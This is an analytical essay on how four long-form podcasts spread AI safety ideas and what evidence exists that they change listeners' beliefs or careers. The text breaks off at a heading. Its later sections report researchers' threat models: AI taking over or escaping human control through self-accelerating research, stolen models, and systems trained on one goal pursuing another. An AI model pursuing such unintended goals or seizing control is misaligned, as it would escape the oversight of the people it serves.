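# Long-form podcasts and interviews as a channel for AI safety ideas

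## What the four shows are, and how AXRP and the FLI Podcast work

A long-form interview is a recorded conversation, usually one to four hours long, published with little editing and often with a transcript. Such interviews have become a common way to explain and debate ideas in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Researchers use them to discuss their papers, campaigners to make their case, and training programmes to find applicants.

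For an interview to matter, someone has to find it, keep listening, understand it, change a belief because of it, and then act, perhaps by applying for a job or writing to a legislator. Each step needs its own evidence, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. A download count includes files that people may never play. Figures on how far people get into a recording measure attention, but measuring comprehension would require testing listeners. To detect a change in belief, someone would have to measure beliefs before and after listening, ideally with a comparison group, since people who choose two hours on AI risk probably worry about it already. Someone who takes a job in the field after years of listening might have taken it anyway, so the last step requires evidence of the show's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would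 have happened without it.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose 10,000 people find an episode and half of those remaining get through each of the four later steps. Then 625 people act. If only a fifth get through each step, 16 do. These shares are invented, but both outcomes are compatible with the same download figure, which is often the only figure anyone has. People can also skip steps. A listener who accepted the argument long ago may act because a guest mentions a vacancy.

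Four English-language shows cover most of the range from specialist to broad audience.

| Show | Host | Start | Publisher | Funding | Aimed at | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXRP | Daniel Filan | December 2020 | Filan | Long-Term Future Fund grants, listener donations | People who do or follow AI safety research | 1 to 2¼ hours |
| FLI Podcast | Gus Docker | 2015 | Future of Life Institute | The institute | General listeners interested in technology and its risks | 50 to 90 minutes |
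| 80,000 Hours Podcast | Rob Wiblin, Luisa Rodriguez and others | 2017 | 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit | Philanthropic donations | People who want to do good through their work | 2 to 4 hours |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Dwarkesh Patel | 2020 | Patel | Mainly sponsors | The technology industry and curious outsiders | 1 to 3 hours |

### AXRP: researchers answer for their papers

The AI X-risk Research Podcast has a narrow focus. Filan talks with researchers about their papers and tries to understand why they wrote them and how the work might make an existential catastrophe less likely, by which he means AI permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential. When he started the podcast, he was a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group based in Berkeley. His first three guests came from the same group, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan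 Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). The range has widened a good deal since then, with interviews of Scott Garrabrant on a piece of fairly pure mathematics, Gabriel Weil on suing AI companies, and Tom Davidson on how AI might help a small group stage a coup.

Play Podcasts' directory page *AXRP* lists 62 episodes totaling about 100 hours, with a median length of 1 hour 47 minutes. The busiest year was 2024, with 17 episodes. Filan doesn't rush to cover the news. *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years, came out in April 2025, but the episode with its co-author Eli Lifland, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), came out only in August 2026. Filan introduced it with the words "At long last".

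Every episode comes with a full transcript, divided under headings. Filan reposts the transcripts on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. LessWrong's *AXRP* page lists a reading time of 46 minutes for one 1-hour-47-minute episode, less than half the listening time. Download counts don't include people who read the transcripts instead of listening.

Asya Bergal made the case for interviews in the *May 2021* grant report (2021) of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that grew out of the effective altruism movement, when the fund first funded AXRP. She wrote that she had sometimes understood research better from a talk than from the paper, and that at least one AXRP listener had found the same. She also argued that informal conversation can reveal why researchers did the work and how confident they are in each conclusion, which is often hard to tell from published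 papers.

Filan's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) is a good place to check that claim. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Rein co-wrote its March 2025 paper on "time horizons". METR times people on tasks that take them from a few seconds to about ten hours, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and looks at how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

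Filan starts by asking for examples of tasks. An easy one is to pick which of several files probably contains a password, which GPT-2, a model from 2019, could do. Filan then asks how GPT-2 could do a "task" when it only continued text. Rein answers that one can compare the probabilities the model gives to each option, but says this wouldn't work for longer tasks. A task of medium difficulty is to write 20 or 30 lines of code that process a small data file. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled. The repair takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

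He next asks whose completion times METR counts. METR recruits people with relevant expertise, throws out their failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the estimate. Rein says METR drops the failures because some people fail out of boredom or because METR misjudged their expertise, and others quit early to move on to tasks where they have a better chance of a bonus.

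Filan worries that if METR times only the people who succeed at a task, two tasks of quite different difficulty can get the same length. Plenty of people can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes. Far fewer can solve a separable differential equation, but those who can may need about the same time. Rein mostly accepts the premise. He says other benchmarks already measure how much expertise a problem takes, and models do well on those while still failing at fairly ordinary chores. METR wants to exclude expertise and measure something closer to agency, perhaps the number of actions a task requires. But he concedes that this is hard to define, and later says he has become more pessimistic about doing so. I think his answer is honest but incomplete, and someone reading the headline numbers would be unlikely to guess how much they depend on this question.

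Rein also explains how the team arrived at the paper's best-known finding, that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. His colleague Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024 using only that year's models, and it showed a doubling every four months. The slower rate appeared when the team added older models. Since publication, the four-month rate had predicted new models better, and Rein guessed, with "very low confidence", that progress now followed it. He called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate trend lines to 10 or 15 data points.

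Filan and Rein recorded this episode in late September 2025, when the longest time horizon of any AI model was about two and a quarter hours. Rein calculated that if it doubled every four months, it would reach four hours by the end of the year. Filan published the episode in January, and in his introduction he cites a model that had already reached 4 hours 50 minutes.

They also discuss a rival model of the data from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's model assumes that an AI system has a constant risk λ of making a fatal mistake for each hour the task would take a person. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is ln 2/λ. A system with a two-hour horizon would complete a four-hour task a quarter of the time. METR used a logistic curve, which fitted better, but Rein was unsure how to weigh the better fit against the simplicity of Ord's model.

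METR cares most about when AI might start to speed up AI research itself. Rein has only a rule of thumb for this, which is that a horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, would make him much more concerned. He trusts that threshold less since a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers by about 20%, while the developers misjudged the effect. Filan raises a related problem. If research takes five skills and the tests cover four, the untested one could hold everything up. Rein calls this "a pretty legit concern".

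So Bergal's claim holds up well for this episode, at least as a claim about content. Such candour doesn't require a conversation, though. Less than three weeks later, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, and explained that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone. The same note reports a roughly sixfold rise in nine months, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Someone short of time might do better to read the note. We can't tell from either the note or the transcript whether listeners understood, and the Rein transcript drew no comments on LessWrong.

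#### Money and audience

AXRP is cheap to make. The 2021 grant was $5,280, out of $1.65 million the fund gave in that round, and covered audio editing, transcription and recording space. A 2024 grant from the same fund was for $45,000, or $2,500 for each of 18 episodes, though this figure is unconfirmed. The credits of the Rein episode still list the fund, alongside individual patrons. The interviews are free, but in 2024 patrons could pay $5 a month to see Filan's interview notes or $50 for spoken thanks. In an appeal for donations, Filan said they also helped him judge how many people got value from the show and how much time to give it (AXRP, 2023).

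There are few better public measures of *AXRP*'s audience. Bergal reported 200 to 400 downloads per episode in early March 2021. One guide placed that in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts, a comparison she called "pretty dubious". More recently, *AXRP* had nine ratings on its Apple page, and 82 subscribers and 1,733 plays on the listening app Castbox, but neither set of numbers is an estimate of the whole audience. Most of the LessWrong transcripts have no comments, though a March 2021 post by Ben Pace for a group to watch and discuss one especially mathematical episode drew 45 comments.

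Filan's 2023 appeal included a short survey on listeners' career stage, but no results are public. A survey he ran in 2022 is more informative. It asked people interested in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) to rate about two dozen resources, and he had others promote it so that respondents wouldn't realise it was his. People paid to do technical alignment research gave AXRP 2.8 out of 4 for usefulness. They were very likely to recommend it to one another (3.3 out of 4) but much less likely to recommend it to newcomers (1.9). Filan found this a little disappointing, as he had hoped to help people who were still getting into the field. The published totals imply that only about eight of those professionals rated the show, so the exact scores are unreliable. The pattern is still believable, because the Rein transcript is clearly demanding for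 a beginner.

#### The feed as a noticeboard

In September 2024, AXRP's *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024) announced that applications were open until 6 October for MATS, which trains people for AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors. Filan named five mentors who had been on the show: Alex Turner, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger, Scott Emmons and Stephen Casper. He disclosed that he worked for MATS and said it wasn't paying him to advertise.

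This is the most direct route from listening to action in AXRP's output. A listener may already have spent two hours hearing a possible supervisor defend their work, which is a better basis for choosing one than a web page. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS advertised ten weeks with housing, meals, a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for computing. Filan published no count of how many listeners applied, or of how many would have missed the deadline without him. People who follow AXRP closely are also likely to hear about MATS elsewhere. MATS could partly measure the podcast's effect by asking on the application form where applicants first heard of the programme and what made them apply.

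### The FLI Podcast: interviews from an organisation with a cause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its podcast is older and larger than AXRP. Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast* page lists 269 episodes since 2015 and about 310 hours of audio, an average of just under 70 minutes per episode. Lucas Perry was an earlier host, and Gus Docker now hosts and directs the show. Docker studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen and is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, according to FLI's *Gus Docker* page.

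Docker's guests talk about far more than technical research. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd discussed how to prepare for artificial general intelligence, and in October Adam Gleave, AXRP's first guest, discussed whether layers of imperfect safeguards could work for AI. The Future of Life Institute's list of 2026 guests includes Carina Prunkl on why AI testing lags behind AI systems, Charlie Bullock on how to govern a technology nobody can predict, Michael Toscano on chatbots and family life, and Emilia Javorsky on what AI can and can't do for cancer research. One listed episode, with Ryan Kidd of MATS, comes from another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, and includes advice for aspiring safety researchers. Most of these episodes require much less background than AXRP.

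The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the podcast, describes it as part of a broader mission that includes grantmaking, education and policy advocacy. The institute deals with the United Nations, the US government and the European Union, and it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The page for *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us* (2026), an October episode with Garrison Lovely, has menus with a "Take action" link and several campaigns, including a Pro-Human AI Declaration.

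An episode from May 2026 shows how closely the podcast can align with the institute's campaigns. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), Docker interviews Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, about his essay series *A Better Path for AI*. Aguirre argues that companies are racing to capture people's attention, then their emotional attachment, then their jobs, and finally to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks these races concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives. He instead wants AI tools built for particular purposes and kept under meaningful human control, with legal liability for harm, limits on access, safeguards from outside the companies, and international cooperation. The institute titled two of the episode's chapters "Pro-human tool AI" and "Defining pro-human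 AI", using the language of its declaration.

The host works for the guest's organisation, and the subject is that organisation's programme, so a listener has less reason to expect the kind of pressure that Filan put on Rein. This doesn't make Aguirre wrong, and the institute is open about who he is. An hour also gives him time to set out a position too complex for a slogan. In Filan (2025), an outsider interviews Aguirre about the institute, though only briefly, at a research workshop. After the May episode with Aguirre, Docker's guests in the autumn included Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, both co-founders of the institute.

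The choice of guests probably matters more than the tone of any one interview. None of the twelve episode summaries on the 2026 list describes a guest arguing that the risks are small or that development should go faster. Peter Wildeford came on to explain why AI is not a "normal technology", but no guest on the list came on to argue the opposite. Twelve summaries are a small sample, and the guests differ on remedies. Bullock wants governments to keep their options open, while Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a global ban on superintelligence. Still, someone who relied on this show alone would hear a good debate about how to respond to the risks but little debate about whether they are serious.

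Miotti's episode is also where the FLI Podcast comes closest to asking listeners to act. In the show notes, the Future of Life Institute links to ControlAI's tools for contacting lawmakers, its global action page and its job openings. The two organisations could supply some of the missing evidence by counting how many people clicked through from the episode and how many then sent a message, but no such count is public.

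FLI publishes no regular download figures for the podcast, no data on how much of an episode people finish, and no survey of what listeners believed or did afterwards. The 2022 survey of alignment resources included the FLI Podcast as an option, but the podcast did not reach the top group on any published measure. The institute advertises a newsletter with more than 70,000 recipients, but nobody has said how many of them listen to the podcast. Even the show's YouTube view count, which should be the easiest figure to settle, was disputed in 2025.

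## The 80,000 Hours Podcast and the evidence that it recruits people

80,000 Hours publishes much more about its podcast's audience than Filan or the Future of Life Institute do about theirs. It is a careers charity, named after the number of hours in an average working life, and it grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Because the charity exists to change what people do for a living, its podcast is probably the best place to look for evidence that long interviews recruit people.

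### A podcast inside a careers service

Rob Wiblin has run the podcast since 2017 and hosted most of it, and Luisa Rodriguez later joined him as a host. They usually interview one guest about one problem at length, and the median episode lasts 2 hours 20 minutes, according to Play Podcasts. In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours archive held 277 episodes, with 90 filed under AI, 28 under engineered pandemics, 25 under global health, 24 under nuclear war and 18 under factory farming. Some episodes are filed under several topics. Someone could subscribe because of an interview on global health and hear the case for worrying about AI a month later.

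Some episodes come close to being job adverts. The title of an early one, with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, began "The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring". Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of AI safety work. The title of a much later Karnofsky episode mentions "dozens of opportunities to make AI safer".

Listeners who want to act can use the charity's other services. Its job board lists about 5,000 roles a year. The 80,000 Hours review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports that 9,444 people applied for its free careers advice in 2024 and that advisers held 1,317 calls, which users rated 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. The charity's headhunters send hiring managers lists of candidates, which they now draw from a database of more than 16,000 people.

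The charity counts outcomes for these services. It knew of 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity through the board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times higher. Its headhunters ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. Fifteen cases in the first part of 2025 passed their rough counterfactual test, which requires that the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. 80,000 Hours reports nothing similar for the podcast, such as the number of listeners who went on to apply for advice or take a job.

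### The listening record

What it does report is time spent listening and watching.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews on the main feed | 24 | 29 | 33 | 31 | 45 |
| Estimated hours, all feeds | 128,881 | 195,902 | 275,194 | 306,205 | 374,880 |
| Subscribers, original feed | 32,369 | 41,190 | 60,738 | 78,445 | 99,416 |

Listening time almost tripled in four years. The 2024 total was 374,880 hours, which 80,000 Hours translates into about 43 people listening at any moment. The podcast accounted for nearly two thirds of the 578,733 hours that people spent on the charity's content that year.

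Hours are a better measure than downloads, but they don't show how unevenly people listen. Even if subscribers had done all the listening in 2024, they would have averaged about 3 hours 46 minutes each that year, which is less than two typical episodes. Some people surely hear nearly everything, so many subscribers must hear very little.

### What the surveys can support

Michelle Hutchinson, who had moved to the podcast from running the charity's advice service, argued for a larger podcast team in *Changes to the 80k podcast* (November 2025). Her first reason was that the show had already had "good impact returns".

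Her main evidence was a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey that asked people what had led them to work on global catastrophic risks (threats of severe worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI). Of the respondents who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% named the podcast as an important part of that influence, the highest share for any of the charity's programmes.

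Hutchinson didn't say how many people were in that group. The nearest published figure is in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya Bergal, who now works at Coefficient Giving. When the survey asked people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any, 66 of 329 (20%) named 80,000 Hours. Only university groups were named more often, at 25%. If Hutchinson's 45% applied to those 66 people, about 30 would have named the podcast, or 9% of all respondents. The real number is probably higher, because 80,000 Hours could have "significantly influenced" people without being among their top four influences. If it had significantly influenced half of all respondents, the podcast's share would be about 22%.

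Even 9% would be impressive for one podcast, but the figure depends on who was surveyed. Open Philanthropy has described in detail how it ran a similar survey in 2020. Staff asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with especially promising careers. They invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got answers from 217, many of whom spent about three hours on it. The response rate was excellent, but people who had listened for years and changed nothing were unlikely to be invited. Eli Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories" in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

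A funder can use the surveys to compare the influences on people who already do this work, but not to estimate what fraction of listeners change careers, because the surveys leave out nearly all the listeners who don't. They also include few of the people the podcast put off.

The surveyors also had some ties to the organisations they asked about. Leaders of several of these organisations, including 80,000 Hours, commented on the design of the 2020 survey, and some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list. Open Philanthropy also funded 80,000 Hours. *80,000 Hours Marketing* (2023) records its October 2023 recommendation of $2.4 million for the charity's advertising. These ties needn't have changed the answers much, since a funder has good reason to find out which of its grants are working.

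#### The EA Survey

Hutchinson's second source was the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs for people in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2024, 59% of respondents named it as important for getting involved in EA, more than named anything else. It also reports that 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections.

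Both figures are for the whole organisation, including its website, job board and advice. On the impact question, about 15% of men and 10% of women chose the podcast itself. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the podcast's share was 20.6% and the website's was 37.1%. The lower 2024 figures for the podcast don't show a decline, because the 2024 question asked only about the previous twelve months and the rules on how many answers people could choose had changed. Getting involved in EA also doesn't always mean working on AI safety, since many people in the movement mainly give to global health charities.

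By contrast, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely", so the respondents chose themselves. Nearly a fifth of them reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. When the analysts left those people out, the 59% fell only to 53%, and 80,000 Hours still came first. But people who had lost interest in the movement were much less likely to respond.

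The 2020 survey did include a question about harm, and 9.6% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had had a negative effect on their involvement in EA. Only personal contacts were named more often. Rethink Priorities thought this was likely because more people had come across these two than other sources. For one of its own user surveys, 80,000 Hours had team leads write personally to people their programmes had affected, which probably drew more favourable answers.

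#### Two anecdotes

Career stories help to explain why the missing counterfactual is a problem. In *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast!*, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) describes working in the water industry for three years, mostly on desalination, before moving to AI risk in late 2023. Qureshi spent a year researching when transformative AI might arrive, then joined 80,000 Hours as a researcher and writer. When Qureshi first heard the podcast, she thought Rodriguez had "an incredibly cool job", and she now has the same job. But Qureshi doesn't say that the podcast caused her career change, or even whether she first heard it before the change.

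Bergal tells another story, about someone called Catherine, who found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university. The story mentions the charity but not the podcast. Catherine then read a book on effective altruism, joined the Oxford student group, argued about AI safety with friends there, did two research fellowships, and applied to Open Philanthropy. Catherine might have joined the Oxford group without finding 80,000 Hours, and the website might have had no effect without those friends. Giving each influence full credit would therefore count one career several times.

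Bergal suspects that people often follow the ideas online in a more detached way for a while before events make them take a career change seriously. If that's right, a podcast may matter most as preparation, and surveys of "important" influences will combine those that prepared people with those that finally prompted them.

80,000 Hours could get better evidence fairly cheaply. It had 562,535 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024, and it could recommend an episode to a random half of them, then count applications for careers advice from each half over the following year. This experiment would miss slow changes of mind, and the difference might be too small to detect, but the two halves would differ only by chance before the recommendation.

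### Buying an audience, and being recommended one

The charity has learned that a growing audience can be a poor guide to recruitment. Over two and a half years it spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and on sponsoring YouTube creators. The results mostly met or beat its expectations, and newsletter subscribers doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, staff analysed the impact and found that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as they had hoped. 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing spending from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year. It didn't publish a cost per promising user or explain how it decided who was promising, so outsiders can't tell how far the adverts fell short.

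Those adverts promoted the charity in general, so the finding doesn't directly count against the podcast. But a change in the podcast's own audience raises the same question. The team began to put video first in late 2024, and YouTube's share of listening and watching time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. (These figures exclude AI in Context, the charity's separate documentary channel.) If listening elsewhere stayed at its 2024 level of about 25,000 hours a month, people watched about 44,000 hours on YouTube that June, seven times the monthly average for 2024.

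80,000 Hours said that this growth might be less exciting than growth elsewhere, because YouTube viewers may be less engaged. Hutchinson said they might turn out to be "much worse" than other audiences, in which case the team might make fewer, better episodes. She said that people on YouTube rarely find new episodes through a subscription. Most presumably click on a recommendation and may never return. Still, someone who chooses to watch an hour of an interview is more promising than someone who sees an advert, and a newcomer is more useful to reach than a listener who already agrees. Nobody has published figures showing which of these effects is larger.

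### The turn to AI

80,000 Hours announced in early 2025 that it would focus its new work on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. Few people were working on the risks, and governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for AI. The charity said it didn't have enough staff to cover AI well while also covering everything else. It kept its older material online but became much more selective about new work on other subjects.

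80,000 Hours called its decision to focus on AI a bet and acknowledged that other causes would get less attention. One reader replied that it should have launched the AI work under a new name and kept a broad careers service under the old one, because newer groups couldn't quickly match a reputation built over thirteen years. The charity answered that the question was how to use its existing staff and website, and that the site didn't convey how urgent the charity thought AI was.

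The change was larger for the podcast than for the advice service, which already prioritized people interested in AI. In November 2025 Hutchinson expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future. She wrote that more and more people in positions of power had to make decisions about AI without a background in it, and she wanted the show to guide what they did in their current roles as well as where they worked next. University students had become less of a priority because they would take longer to reach jobs where they could help. An 80,000 Hours job advert from that month described the target audience as the people "building and governing transformative AI".

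Many of the replies to Hutchinson's post came from unhappy listeners. Matt Lerner thought AI was critically important, but his central complaint was that the show had become "a niche podcast for people who already think AI is very important". He couldn't imagine it drawing anyone new into the field, because people who weren't already interested would never listen. He listened much less than before and had mostly stopped sharing episodes with friends outside EA. Those friends, he wrote, would happily have listened to three hours about vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. Another listener had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change. A third, who worked in AI and cared about safety, found the AI episodes repetitive.

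These are a few self-selected people on a forum for effective altruists, and 80,000 Hours put total listening about 60% above the previous year. But personal recommendations probably bring in people who trust the person recommending, and a surge of YouTube viewers could easily hide the loss of those listeners.

Wiblin conceded that he had already begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, and said he needed "more unexpected guests" and a wider range of topics. But he didn't accept that a duller show must be less useful. He said the AI Policy Podcast was much less interesting than his own show used to be, yet very influential. A show can try to persuade people who aren't convinced, or it can supply useful material to people who are being convinced by other means. He also pointed out that an interview full of familiar arguments might bore a subscriber but still persuade a new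 viewer who came to it through a YouTube recommendation. Hutchinson added that the team was considering separate feeds for new hosts, perhaps with different audiences.

Wiblin's defence is reasonable, but it weakens Hutchinson's case for expansion. The people in the 2023 survey had heard a show that covered global health, animals, pandemics and AI. Their answers are evidence that the old show helped to recruit people, but they provide little evidence about whether a show mostly about AI can do the same, or whether it can improve the decisions of officials and AI company staff. The charity's public evidence for that newer aim is that people in government and at leading AI companies regularly say they find the episodes useful. That's encouraging, but 80,000 Hours hasn't published how many people have said this or an example of a decision that changed.

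In 2026 the show stayed focused on AI and grew. In February Wiblin and Rodriguez released long interviews with Ajeya Cotra, on AI companies' plans to use AI to make AI safe, and with Max Harms, on why teaching AI right from wrong might be disastrous. They also introduced a new format with a 25-minute explainer on how AGI forecasts had shifted, and re-ran an old interview on depression and anxiety. By the spring 80,000 Hours had dropped "the world's most pressing problems" from its description of the show, which now mentioned only artificial intelligence. An April episode criticized the widely repeated statistic that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. In May Benjamin Todd came on to discuss the charity's new careers book.

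One commenter had suggested inviting prominent researchers who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI, and named François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. In July, the archive listed none of them as guests, although Toby Ord, who questions some of the industry's favourite trends, had appeared in 2025.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported that the charity had reached 50 staff and that new hires were due to take the podcast team from seven to ten. By August the team had four hosts and a Substack newsletter, and had been renamed the studio team. Listeners could join an advisory group and answer a short survey after each episode. Lucia De Santis's list of vacancies that month included a post for someone to take on work that was being neglected. The first task listed for that post was evaluating the impact of episodes.

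## The Dwarkesh Podcast and the public argument about AI risk

Dwarkesh Patel started his podcast in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and called it *The Lunar Society* after an eighteenth-century British dining club. No charity or campaign backs him, and the show wasn't originally about AI. He still records long episodes on other subjects, such as *Robert Caro* (2026), a conversation with the 91-year-old biographer. But AI became his main subject, and people who disagree about it come on to explain their views. His guests have included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, as well as safety researchers such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. The 80,000 Hours listener who wanted to hear François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun could have heard the first two on Patel's show. Chollet came on in 2024 and Sutton in 2025, both to argue that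 language models are the wrong route to general intelligence.

Sponsors pay for most of the podcast, and many of them want to reach people who build AI. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander presented the *AI 2027* scenario in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. The show notes carried an advert from Scale, which supplies training data, inviting AI engineers to "go beyond the current frontier". One sponsor of a November 2026 episode on AI takeover sells a sign-up system for AI agents. Patel therefore has a commercial reason to keep AI engineers listening and AI executives willing to appear, but he has still hosted guests who want those engineers to stop work.

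Patel prepares heavily for interviews. His notes for one with Musk were substantial enough to publish as a blog post on putting AI chips in space. In January 2026, according to the podcast's archive, he offered scouts $100 an hour to help him find guests. He was ideally looking for scouts who were graduate students, postdocs or people working in fields such as biology, economics and hardware.

### Fame as evidence

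Tharin Pillay called the podcast "vital listening for those working on the technology" in *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), an entry in TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The Economist wrote in *The man who has the ear of Silicon Valley* (2025) that Patel "rose from nowhere to become Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". The New York Times profiled him in April 2026. By December he had more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, according to Kyle Paoletta in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026).

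None of this measures what listeners believed or did afterwards. Pillay reported praise from Zuckerberg, who had been a guest that April and had reason to like a show that gave him an hour or more to talk. The subscriber count includes people who may rarely listen, or who may have subscribed for other topics, such as why Russia lost the Cold War. The listeners who matter most to the show's reputation, AI researchers and executives, also hear these arguments from colleagues every day, so it's hard to tell what an episode adds. For 80,000 Hours, there are surveys of people who changed careers, but there is no comparable public survey of Patel's audience.

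### Paul Christiano, November 2026

Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a 99-minute conversation released on 16 November, allows a closer look because Christiano had made much the same argument on stage the week before. Christiano runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He previously led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

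Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Patel summarized this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI increasingly does the work of AI development. Better models do more and better research, which produces better models, and at some point people quite likely lose control of the process. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if companies race ahead without precautions.

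The 1 in 3 figure is the chance that such a system will exist, assuming no slowdown, while the 10% figure is the chance that AI actually takes over, allowing for a possible slowdown. Patel's title, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", is only about what AI could do.

Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms now and to resume when they can protect the results. He argues that if a company with weak security builds a dangerous model, notices the danger and stops, a foreign government can steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. Stopping would then gain little safety and give away the lead, so the company would be reluctant to do it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both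 OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work. He thought the repairs would take months, possibly six to 12, and admitted that few people shared his view.

#### How Patel tested him

Christiano began with "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". Patel asked whether he meant a risk of AI taking over, and then how large it was. Constantin's headline came from Christiano's answer.

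According to the chapter times, the two spent nearly 18 minutes on the theft of models, about six on the case for pausing now instead of later, and 23 on whether a system trained inside a data centre could cope with the world outside it. The takeover scenario depends heavily on that last question, since a model can be superb at code and mathematics and still be bad at running a coup. Patel also asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had found, AI progress had doubled. They spent under six minutes on this, although an economist would probably have asked it first.

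Patel helped Christiano's case on security by citing researchers who had used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI news, wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that "more than usual" the episode was a chance for Christiano to deliver an urgent message. Mowshowitz considered that message more important than his own comments on it, so he didn't mean this as a criticism. But this emphasis on delivering a message limits what the interview can establish. Patel mostly checked whether the story held together and made Christiano fill in the gaps. He pushed less on whether the explosive speed-up was likely, which he largely believes himself.

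#### The same guest with other hosts

Rob Wiblin had interviewed Christiano for 80,000 Hours in 2018, and Daniel Filan had interviewed him for AXRP in 2021. Wiblin assumed his listeners were intelligent and might be choosing a career. He had Christiano explain the alignment problem, OpenAI's proposed methods, and why he then expected AI to transform the world gradually, not explosively. Filan asked how AI could threaten humanity's future, then moved on to technical distinctions, such as between training a system on the wrong goal and training it on the right goal but getting a system that pursues another.

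These habits also appear in the two podcasts' interviews about *AI 2027*. Luisa Rodriguez's conversation with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours includes a section headed "Who's Daniel Kokotajlo?" In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Filan restates the scenario's claims as he understands them and asks, "Is that roughly fair?" Lifland agrees and adds that the scenario's writers gave the particular goals of the AIs in their story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, which a reader of the scenario could easily miss.

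Patel assumes that listeners have kept up. In his first interview with Christiano, in 2023, he cited an earlier guest's idea that an intelligence explosion might fit a thousand years of progress into a month. He then asked whether people would really want "gods who are enslaved forever", according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. A newcomer would be lost, but regular listeners hear a question that Christiano probably hadn't answered often. In the same interview, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star. Three years later he gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year. The two forecasts are for slightly different events, but the later one gives a much higher chance over a much shorter period. One reason he gave was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical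 results in about a month.

#### Lectures or podcast?

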